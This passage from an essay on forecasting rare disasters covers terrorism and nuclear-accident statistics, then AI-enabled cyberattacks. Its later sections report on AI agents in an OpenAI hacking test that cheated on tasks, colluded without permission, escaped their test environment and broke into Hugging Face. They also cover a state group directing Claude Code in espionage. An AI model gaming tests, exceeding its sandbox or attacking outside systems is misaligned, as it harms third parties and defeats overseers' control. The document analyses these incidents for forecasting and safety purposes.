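For someone who already believed the power law, September 11 was one more data point among about a thousand. Adding it lowers the exponent from 1.40 to 1.39, which makes any later severe attack about 5% more likely to be as deadly. This fits Alexander's claim that the attacks should have changed few beliefs. But anyone who had assumed that terrorists could never kill more than a thousand people at once had to abandon that belief.

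Several statisticians questioned the power law in replies in the journal. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, looked at attacks with explosives, where the power law does not fit the 40 to 50 deadliest. When he fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest, the estimated chance of an explosives attack on the scale of September 11 fell from 37% to about 4%. Schoenberg (2013), in a reply with the same title, suggested that a lighter-tailed curve from earthquake research might make September 11 an outlier after all. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data. In two of their six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

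Clauset and Woodard answered in a *Rejoinder* (2013) that more flexible curves can overfit small samples, and that only the power law had published explanations of how such a pattern of attack sizes could arise. They accepted that statistics offers no clear way to choose between curves that fit the data well but imply different probabilities of extreme events. A forecaster who can't choose between them should keep several curves and report the range of estimates, as Clauset and Woodard did.

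### The forecast decade and after

No attack between 2012 and 2021 was as deadly as September 11. How much that shows depends on how many attacks there were. START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, counted 11,952 attacks in 2013 (*Majority of 2013 terrorist attacks occurred in just a few countries*), and Miller (2015) counted more than 16,800 in 2014 (*Overview*). These totals include attacks that killed nobody. In START's data up to 2007, 39% of attacks were deadly. If that share held, there were roughly 4,700 deadly attacks in 2013 and 6,600 in 2014. Both figures are between the middle and highest scenarios, but START defines terrorism more broadly than the database behind the forecast, so the middle scenario may be closer.

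In that scenario, a decade without such an attack had a 54% chance under the power law and an 81% chance under the log-normal. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 only slightly favors the log-normal, which has the lighter tail. With 10,000 deadly attacks a year, the chances would have been 6% and 36%, and the ratio about 6.

On October 7, 2023, militants led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics & Peace, calls it the deadliest attack since September 11. CSIS's *Hamas's October 7 Attack* ranks it third since 1970, excluding attacks on military targets and massacres in campaigns of ethnic cleansing. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law implies an expected 2.4 attacks with at least 1,200 deaths each from 2012 through 2023. The two rankings allow for one or two such attacks in that period, which is consistent with the power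 law.

Attacks have since become less common. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* counts 2,944 incidents and 5,582 deaths in 2025, compared with a peak of 10,882 deaths in 2015. When attacks become less common, forecasters should lower their probability of another very large one roughly in proportion, even if the distribution of attack sizes hasn't changed.

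Rates can also change in ways that past data don't show. In another reply to Clauset and Woodard, White (2013) gives the example of US presidents. No president was assassinated before 1865, but assassins killed three of the ten who served between then and 1901. Using only the past record, a forecaster in 1864 would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, and a forecaster in 1902 would have expected five in the twentieth century, when there was only one.

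### What a single severity can tell

Clauset and Woodard estimated a curve from thousands of attacks. After the first event of a new kind, a forecaster has only one severity to work from. If severities are independent draws from one unchanging continuous distribution, the second event will be worse than the first with probability 1/2, because either order is equally likely and an exact tie has probability zero.

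The same argument works for more events. Among the first event and n later ones, each has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of being the worst. The worst of the later events therefore exceeds the first with probability

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

If n more events follow the first, the chance that at least one of them is worse than the first is n/(n+1), whatever the shape of the distribution they all come from. That is 75% for three later events and 90% for nine. The formula applies to an event chosen because it came first, so it doesn't apply to September 11, which stands out because it was the worst. Using it there would give a 99.9% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 severe attacks would be deadlier, while the power law gives about 32%.

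To find out how much worse a later event might be, the forecaster needs the shape of the tail. For a power law with minimum severity m, the chance that the next event is at least k times as bad as a first event of size x is

(kx/m)^−A = k^−A × (x/m)^−A

Here (x/m)^−A is the chance of an event at least as bad as the first. Since the first event is itself a random draw, this chance is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and its average is 1/2. So before she knows the size of the first event, the chance that the next will be at least k times as bad is

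k^−A / 2

With A = 1 and k = 10, this is 0.1/2, or 5%. For at least one of the next ten events, compounding ten separate 5% chances would give 40%. That is slightly too high, because all ten comparisons share the same first event. If it happened to be severe, all ten later events are unlikely to be ten times worse. Writing u for (x/m)^−A and averaging over its possible values gives

1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.1u)^10 du = 1 − (1 − 0.9^11)/1.1 = 38%

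| Exponent A | Next event at least 10 times as bad | At least one of the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1.4 (severe terrorist attacks) | 2% | 18% |
| 1 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.55 (nuclear accident costs) | 14% | 69% |

If the forecaster knows the minimum severity, m, she can also learn about the exponent, A, from the size of the first event. Suppose she gives even odds to A = 1 and A = 2. Dividing the two probability densities shows that a first event of size x is x/(2m) times as probable under A = 1, which has the heavier tail, as under A = 2. An event at the minimum severity lowers the probability of A = 1 from 50% to 33%, the lowest that any single event can take it. An event 100 times the minimum raises it to 98%.

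The 50% chance that the second event is worse also depends on events not becoming more severe over time. If A = 1 and the scale of harm doubles between the first event and the second, that chance rises to 75%.

### Nuclear accidents: frequency and severity moved separately

The exponent of 0.55 comes from Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting $6 million for every death. For the accidents that cost at least $20 million, they examined how frequency and cost changed after the major disasters.

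After Three Mile Island, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the extremes became worse. The probability of very high costs had previously fallen off exponentially, but it now followed a power law with a very heavy tail. After Chernobyl, accidents became less frequent, and the rate settled at about 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. The distribution of costs showed no detectable change between the 1980s and later years. So a forecaster would have been wrong to conclude that the worst accidents would be milder because accidents had become rarer or because most had become cheaper.

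The link to Three Mile Island is uncertain. Wheatley and colleagues think new safety measures may have suppressed medium-sized accidents, but they also suggest the industry may have reported more small ones, which would lower the median cost without making any accident cheaper. They compared only 44 accidents before 1980 with 59 after, and chose the dividing date after seeing an apparent change in the data. A few disasters also dominate the later costs. In the published version (2017), Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

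A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so the expected cost of an accident depends on the highest possible cost. With an exponent of 0.55, the average is about $1.4 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, $4 billion if the limit is ten times higher and $11 billion if it is a hundred times higher. Wheatley and colleagues saw no sign of a limit in the data and pointed out that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

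They also found that the four largest radiation releases formed a cluster, far larger than the smaller releases would suggest, as if accidents ran out of control past some threshold. This finding rests on only 15 releases, but *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* found a similar pattern in a much larger set of near misses. If the pattern is real, the worst accidents follow a different distribution from the smaller ones, and a curve fitted to the smaller ones will underestimate the danger.

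### When a mild first event is reassuring

A mild first event is good evidence of mild later events only if something about the mechanism caps the harm. Mildness alone is weak evidence of a cap, just as a single mild break-in was weak evidence that few break-ins do great damage. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that harm follows a power law with A = 1 and a minimum of one unit, or that it is capped at ten units. A first event below ten units raises the probability of a cap to only 53%, and ten such events would raise it to 74%.

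Investigating the mechanism can settle the matter much faster. Mohler asked whether attacks with knives or guns could kill tens of thousands of people. If they can't, the power law for those weapons must stop holding above some death toll, and a forecaster can allow for this without waiting for more attacks. After a reactor accident, she would want to know why little radiation reached the public. If a containment building held it in, other plants with the same kind of building have some protection too. If the wind happened to blow out to sea, the next accident could be much worse.

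A cap on losses may also protect only some of the people at risk. Insurers limit what they will pay for a nuclear accident, but governments and the public bear any losses above that limit. The dispute over the harmless outcome at Hugging Face likewise depends on whether anything about the break-in limited the damage. If the only limit was the AI system's lack of skill, that limit will disappear as AI systems improve.

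## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by AI: forecasting questions on cyberattacks

Anthropic's tests in 2025 showed AI systems' hacking abilities doubling in six months, and on November 13 the company disclosed that a hacking group had used those abilities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. The company concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

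Hackers had used AI before, but people did much less of the work in this campaign. In a case Anthropic had found in June, people still directed the operation. In this one, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. In its full report, Anthropic claims that this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention, and the first documented case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets to gather intelligence.

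### Doubts about the account

Some of the doubts came from Anthropic's own staff. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the software that directed Claude, and that building it was the hardest part. People also reviewed Claude's output at several stages, with good reason, since Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. The figure of 80 to 90% covers tactical work, so it seems to leave out building the software.

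Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack for others to check and had described only off-the-shelf methods. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) found that many people in the security industry were underwhelmed. Anthropic also corrected its account the day after publishing it. The account had given the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but Claude had made thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

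Even if Beaumont is right that the methods were ordinary, forecasters should still expect more attacks. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. If AI lets one person do the work of ten, the same number of hackers can attempt up to ten times as many break-ins without any new method.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a major American model, whose maker was likely to notice, when it could have built something private. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen. If so, quieter groups may have run similar campaigns earlier, on models that nobody monitors. If a fraction d of such campaigns comes to light, the first one the public hears of is, on average, number 1/d, which is the fifth campaign if d is 20% and the twentieth if d is 5%.

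### Earlier questions and their thresholds

Forecasters had been estimating the chances of AI-assisted attacks for more than two years. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether a major attack would make important use of large language models before 2025. *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, by Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred, asked about thefts blamed on an AI cyberattack. Their *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) set a much higher threshold for harm. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) drew only three forecasters, but it was the only one of the four with a deadline after the campaign.

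| Event and deadline | Forecasters | Crowd forecast | Outcome | What the 2025 campaign lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack using language models, before 2025 | 132 | 0.4% | No | Perhaps only the date, depending on the meaning of "major" |
| Theft of intellectual property worth over $10 million, before 2025 | 63 | 5% | – | The date and a published value for the stolen data |
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, before 2025 | 84 | 0.5% | No | The date and the disaster |
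| Large-scale cyberattack with generative AI as an important cause, by the end of 2025 | 3 | 19% | – | Perhaps nothing, depending on the meaning of "large-scale" |

Whether the campaign was a first occurrence therefore depends on the question. Anthropic called it a large-scale cyberattack, and someone who accepted that description could count it under the last question, but nobody could count it as a billion-dollar disaster. The theft question is the hardest to settle. The hackers took private data, but spies rarely announce what they have stolen, and victims have little reason to publish its value. The question also requires that people "widely" attribute the theft to AI, and Easterly's doubts about Claude's contribution would apply even if the value of the theft were known.

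The crowd's median for the theft question was 5%, but its mean was 10.1%, because some forecasters gave much higher probabilities. A theft would be a big surprise to the median forecaster but not to those who gave the higher probabilities, so they would be justified in reacting differently.

The 0.4% and 0.5% were the crowd's last forecasts before the questions closed, when almost no time remained for a major AI-assisted attack, so they aren't estimates of the chance of one in a year. A 0.4% chance in one week is the same rate as a 19% chance in a year. Nobody can convert the closing forecasts exactly, because they probably included some older estimates and some allowance for attacks that had happened but not yet come to light.

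The cyber question in the AI Digest's annual survey of AI forecasts for 2025 was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. This avoided disputes over harm and attribution, because the answer depended on what OpenAI believed its models could do and could be Yes without an attack. The median forecast among the 421 people surveyed was 60%, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

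The survey also asked respondents to forecast the best AI score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, by the end of 2025. The best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI found that many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores. Anyone who made the median forecast should have raised their estimate of AI hacking ability during 2025, even if Anthropic had not caught anyone using AI to hack.

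Epoch AI's review also contains a rare measurement of an overreaction. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which the previous best score was 2%. After this result, the median forecast for the end of 2025 rose from about 30% below the eventual score to about 10% above it. The median had moved about a third too far, but it was still much closer to the eventual score.

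### The RAND question

On December 19, 2025, five weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, the RAND research organization's forecasting site, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, opened a question that cited the campaign as background. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 1, 2026. The 67 forecasters gave a final crowd forecast of 4%, and the question resolved No.

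The harm threshold was low. An outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough, and a credible report calling the attack "AI-enabled" would establish the role of AI. The other conditions were much stricter. A government, a major security company or a similar body had to link the attackers to a state. Pure espionage did not count, and neither did blocked attacks or outages caused solely by defenders shutting systems down. The target also had to be in one of 19 listed countries, which included only some members of the European Union. A repeat of the 2025 campaign would have met the conditions on AI and state sponsorship, but it would not have counted because it was espionage.

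A forecast can be low even when attacks are common if an attack must meet several conditions to count. Suppose that a quarter of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure cause a disruption that counts, that investigators link a quarter to a state in time, and that credible reports mention AI in a quarter. If these conditions are independent, one attack in 64 qualifies. A 4% forecast then corresponds to 0.041 expected qualifying attacks, or about 2.6 AI-assisted attacks in total. If only one attack in 1,000 qualifies, a 4% forecast corresponds to about 41 AI-assisted attacks.

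The question cannot show how forecasters reacted to the disclosure, because it opened afterwards. The No resolution is also weak evidence, since it favors a forecast of 4% over one of 20% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Reports of AI-assisted attacks increased sharply a few months after the RAND question closed. On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of software flaws that AI was finding, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September, which would mean the increase had already begun when Horne predicted it.

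The NCSC thought that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that automated hacking tools and cheap open models had made attacks faster and cheaper. Klein's team of ten had implied this kind of growth a year earlier. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC also forecast that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Nobody will be able to score this forecast properly, because it gives no probability or harm threshold.

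On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The FBI named no victims or culprits (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The warning gives no count of attacks, so a forecaster can't use it to calculate a rate.

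An attack on the European Commission would not have produced a Yes under the RAND rules, even if it had happened before July. The Commission detected the attack on October 22 and later described it as an "AI-generated cyber campaign". Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) calls it the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that it disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days, far longer than two hours. But the Commission is an EU body in Belgium, which was not on RAND's list, and it named no attacker. It had also taken several services offline itself as a precaution.

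Japan has the best numbers. The table shows reports of data breaches through unauthorized access, taken from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends by the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The last column covers only breaches whose size was known.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Share affecting over 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
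| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6.2% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 2.0% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 4.7% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2.5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 6.8% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 6.9% |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 7.1% |

The daily rate rose fivefold between September and October, while the share of large breaches hardly changed. Based on these figures, a forecaster should have raised her estimate of frequency a lot and her estimate of severity very little. But the sizes of nearly a quarter of the October breaches were still unknown, so the share of large breaches may change.

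The regulator's counts include attacks without AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but gives no share that would let a forecaster separate them from the rest. The counts are preliminary and leave out finance and telecommunications. A company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same break-in. If one break-in at a large contractor led to dozens of reports, the number of attacks rose by less than the number of reports did.

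### Updating when the rate is growing

The earlier calculations for lab leaks and reactors mostly assumed a constant rate. If the rate doubles every period, the recent past counts for far more. Suppose a forecaster expects one attack in the first half-year, then two, four and eight. She expects 15 attacks in those first two years and 16 in the half-year that follows. In general,

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

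so each new period is expected to bring about as many attacks as all earlier time together.

This changes both how reassuring a quiet record is and what a first event implies. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule can handle a growing rate if exposure grows along with it. After S events, the chance of at least one more is

1 − (1 + future exposure / past exposure)^−(S + 1)

For a forecaster who has watched for five years, the next half-year adds a tenth as much exposure as those five years if the rate is constant, but about as much as all five years combined if the rate doubles every half-year.

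| Forecast after five years of watching | Constant rate | Rate doubling every half-year |
|---|---|---|
| An event in the next half-year, if there has been none | 9% | 50% |
| An event in the next half-year, if there has been one | 17% | 75% |
| An event in the next two years, if there has been one | 49% | 99.6% |

If the rate keeps doubling, the forecast for the next half-year stays at about 50% however long the quiet lasts, because the growth in exposure offsets the evidence from the quiet period. The date the forecaster started watching also matters much less. If she had watched for ten years instead of five before the first event, her forecast for the next half-year would be 9% instead of 17% under a constant rate, but 75% in both cases under a doubling rate.

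The date of the event is also evidence about which column to use. Given one event in the five years, the chance that it fell in the last half-year is 10% under a constant rate and 50% under a doubling rate. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a forecaster who had given the two columns even odds should now give the doubling rate 83%. Her forecast for the next half-year becomes 0.83 × 75% + 0.17 × 17%, or about 65%. An event in the first half-year would have been strong evidence for a constant rate.

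Growth also turns errors in frequency into errors in timing. If the rate of attacks doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a forecaster whose estimate of the current rate is ten times too low will expect it to reach any given level about 20 months too late. People who disagree tenfold about the danger today may therefore disagree by less than two years about when it will become serious.

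The same arithmetic makes the RAND result much less comforting. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance of a qualifying attack in the first half of 2026. Setting aside the slight reassurance from the question resolving No, the chance of such an attack in the following 18 months is 12% if the rate stays constant and 43% if it doubles every half-year.

Anthropic's six-month doubling time was for ability in tests, and attacks don't have to grow at the same rate. In Japan the two rates were close for a while. Reports rose from 166 in April to 303 in September, a doubling time of just under six months. The April to September total of 1,264 slightly exceeded the 1,256 reports that Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives for the whole previous fiscal year.

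Both models greatly underestimated the number of reports in the first 16 days of October. A forecaster who used the average rate since April would have expected about 110, and one who projected the doubling would have expected about 180, but there were 830. At the earlier pace, growth that large would have taken 14 months. A smooth curve misses such jumps, which can happen when a new tool spreads or when attackers find a weakness that many organizations share. The doubling model was closer, but a forecaster should also give some probability to sudden jumps. She can't project the October jump forward for long, though, because attackers will run out of easy targets and defenders will repair the weaknesses being exploited.

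### What wider access would do: the GovAI worm study

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, asked forecasters about one possible step of this kind. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and the study covered worms that destroy or lock up data.

Halstead and Righetti's main precedent is the April 2017 leak of hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used the tools in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion and $10 billion, respectively. They conclude that the scarcity of such tools is the main barrier to less skilled hackers launching attacks on this scale.

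Between July 2025 and January 2026, a survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records drew 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Respondents first assumed that AI would improve no further. They then assumed that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop comparable tools within three months, and that anyone could download the models without safeguards. Under the second set of assumptions, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

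Wider access to powerful tools would triple the chance by raising the rate itself, whereas a core melt or a plane crash was mainly evidence about a rate that already existed. Most forecasters should less than triple their forecasts if access widens, because they should already have allowed for the possibility. Suppose the chance of a $10 billion worm is 4% without wider access and 12% with it. A forecaster who gives wider access a 10% probability should forecast 4.8%, then multiply that by 2.5 if access widens. One who gives it a 50% probability should already forecast 8%, and would raise that by only half.

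The tripling is a rough guide because there were so few respondents, and they disagreed widely about how capable mid-level hackers are and how willing states would be to release a worm. The median expert expected AI to provide this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They did not think Mythos had met their condition, since Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards, but they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of similar ability would meet it. A respondent who learned this should have raised her probability of wider access, and therefore her overall forecast, but she had no reason to change her answer about what wider access would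 do.

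## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face: what forecasters expected and how they updated

No person chose the target when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas people had stepped in at the main decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack, including the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that block such work in its products. The models got out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

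Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later investigated the models' behavior. They found that hundreds of agents (running copies of the models, each with its own task) had cooperated without permission to cheat on the test, and that the attack grew out of this effort (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

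Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Metaculus forecasters had given numerical estimates for a very similar scenario.

### The forecasts before July 2026

Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that an AI would independently gain unauthorized access before 2025, and the question resolved No. For a companion question with the same wording but a 2033 deadline, they gave 91% in September 2024 and 95% by mid-October. A copy of that question on Manifold, a prediction market, stood at 88%.

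In 2025 the companion question was still open and still at 95%. At the same time, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment was June 6, 2029. At another point that year, it was July 2028.

The 5% forecast implied a higher annual risk than the 95% forecast, unless part of the 5% was for a report that had already appeared. The 5% covered only the last three weeks of 2024, and a 5% chance every three weeks compounds to about 59% over a year. The 95% covered the eight years to 2033, which is equivalent to about 31% a year.

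The median of June 2029 implies a chance of about 16% a year from mid-2025. Reaching 95% by the end of 2032 would then take about 47% a year. If the two crowds had the same kind of event in mind, their forecasts together imply that the yearly chance roughly triples after June 2029.

The break-in appears to satisfy the plain wording of the 2033 question more than six years before the deadline, although Metaculus' administrators resolve questions using the full resolution criteria. The question's background text says "independently" means without human guidance. OpenAI had told its models to hack a program inside the test, but its fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The July 16 announcement would not have settled the question by itself, because a person could still have been directing the attack.

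The timing question is about when an AI gains access, regardless of when that is reported, and the answer depends on which access counts. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11, but they had already gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal services on June 26. The incident that Anthropic later found in its old records dates from January.

The difference changes how early the event looks. In the version of the forecast with the July 2028 median, a quarter of the probability lay before January 30, 2027. If that quarter is spread evenly from the question's opening in May 2025, about 17% falls before the Hugging Face break-in and about 10% before the January incident. Even a good forecaster will see about one event in six arrive as early as the break-in did, so under the July 2028 median, the early arrival gives little reason to fault the crowd's forecast.

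### What an early date is worth

Someone who had given a 95% chance of a break-in before 2033 already expected one, so nearly everything they learned from it came from when it happened.

Suppose a forecaster has two theories of how fast AI is becoming dangerous. A break-in by mid-2026 had a 30% chance under the fast theory and a 5% chance under the slow one. The break-in was therefore six times as likely under the fast theory, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. If she had considered the theories equally likely, her forecast would have been 17.5%, about the same as the crowd's, and she should now be 86% sure of the fast theory. If she had given the fast theory only a 10% chance, she should now give it 40%.

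The ratio of 6 is based only on the fact that a break-in happened by mid-2026. She also knows that none had become known before then, which can change the ratio in either direction. The table assumes that she started watching at the start of 2024 and that the slow theory has a constant rate.

| What the forecaster takes into account | Likelihood ratio for the fast theory |
|---|---|
| A break-in by mid-2026 | 6 |
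| First break-in in the last half-year, constant rate under the fast theory | 5.3 |
| First break-in in the last half-year, rate doubling every half-year under the fast theory | 14 |

If the rate is constant, the two years without a break-in count slightly against the fast theory, so the ratio falls. If the fast theory's rate keeps doubling, nearly half of its 30% lies in the last half-year, when the break-in happened. A forecaster who believes that danger grows with ability should therefore treat the date as stronger evidence than the simple ratio suggests.

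How much sooner a forecaster should expect something worse is a separate question. Suppose that in mid-2025 she expected a break-in in mid-2028 and a lasting escape from human control in mid-2031. The break-in came after about one year instead of three.

| How the two events are related | New date for the escape |
|---|---|
| They have separate causes | Mid-2031 |
| The escape follows the break-in by three years | Mid-2029 |
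| Both depend on a single pace of progress, now three times as fast | Mid-2027 |

Even if she is sure which row is right, she should move her forecast only part of the way, because an early date is partly luck. The third row is plausible to the extent that both events depend on hacking skill. But OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards, which could have made the break-in happen earlier even if progress was no faster.

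### Whether the models' ability was news

Epoch AI argued that it wasn't. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could both consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network, using attacks that it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, had seen GPT-5.6 Sol find several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software. Epoch AI conceded that nobody could easily have predicted the details.

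Models can't carry out a break-in without the ability to do so, so the break-in raises the probability that they have that ability to 100%. That is a small step for someone who had followed the tests and was already 95% sure, but a fivefold increase for someone who was 20% sure. Some doubt was reasonable even for the first person, since a real company may be harder to attack than a simulated one. OpenAI itself wrote in July that the incident implied that abilities shown in tests also work in real settings.

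This argument concerns what people could have known in July 2026. Forecasters in 2025 were in a different position, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol later jumped far above the existing trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The ability could therefore be foreseeable by the time of the break-in, even though the break-in came earlier than forecasters had expected in 2025.

It also means that some of the evidence about timing had arrived before July. A forecaster who had already moved toward the fast theory when she saw the new test results can't apply the full ratio of 6 to the break-in. Perhaps, given those results, the chance of a break-in that summer was 40% under the fast theory and 25% under the slow theory, which would make her ratio only 1.6.

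Epoch AI expected many more attacks at least as sophisticated as this one if such abilities became widely available or if AI systems again attacked on their own initiative. OpenAI also predicted in July that such incidents would become more common.

### Whether the models' willingness was news

Epoch AI set aside the models' choice to attack as a separate and very important matter. There had also been hints that models might do this. The AI Security Institute had accidentally given one model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model tried to get into the test's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote of the break-in, "None of this is conceptually new or surprising." AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently matched the best human hackers, and he thought a model that cheats by hacking followed from those two facts.

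Those facts made such an event likely at some point, but they gave no rate. OpenAI's August account helps with the rate because it shows which tasks were involved. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The relevant exposure is therefore closer to the number of attempts at tasks that may be impossible than to the number of test runs. OpenAI also found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the activity. A forecaster who knows how often companies give models such tasks and allow that much reasoning can estimate the frequency much better than one who counts runs.

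Another explanation is that the test itself was at fault. In ExploitGym, a solver must get the answer by using one particular flaw. David Spies, whom Alexander quotes in his later Astral Codex Ten post, considered this bad design because a solver who sees several possible flaws has to guess which one to use. Alexander worried that similar faults in training could teach models that hacking earns more reward than honest work.

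However, OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read about scoring rules that included a check on how an answer was found, and they wrongly assumed those rules applied. The version of the test OpenAI ran had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the case as a sign of goal misgeneralization, in which a model carries a goal from training into situations where its developers never intended it to apply.

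People with similar knowledge reacted very differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused training. Alexander couldn't understand the reaction, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like this. Altman may have believed the literature's argument without giving it much weight, or he may have been reacting to his company's responsibility rather than changing his probability estimates. The pause held up the company's work, so it is better evidence that he really updated than his words are.

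Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, makes the case for a large update on willingness. She began work assuming that a few agents had broken out separately. She found the behavior far more severe than she had expected, or than any misbehavior that companies or researchers had publicly documented. Six months earlier, the typical case was a single agent altering a test or looking at answers it wasn't meant to see. In this incident, a large group of agents worked together for days on ambitious ways to cheat. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover. She expected that within about six months, leading AI agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, though she did not predict a takeover in that time.

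Cotra already knew about the break-in when she started, so her update came entirely from the details. This is consistent with Alexander's lack of surprise, because he had expected an event of this kind, while she learned that this one was worse than she had assumed. An investigation's findings can justify their own update, separate from the event itself. For the 737 MAX, the cause of the crash was stronger evidence about the risk to the next flight than the crash alone.

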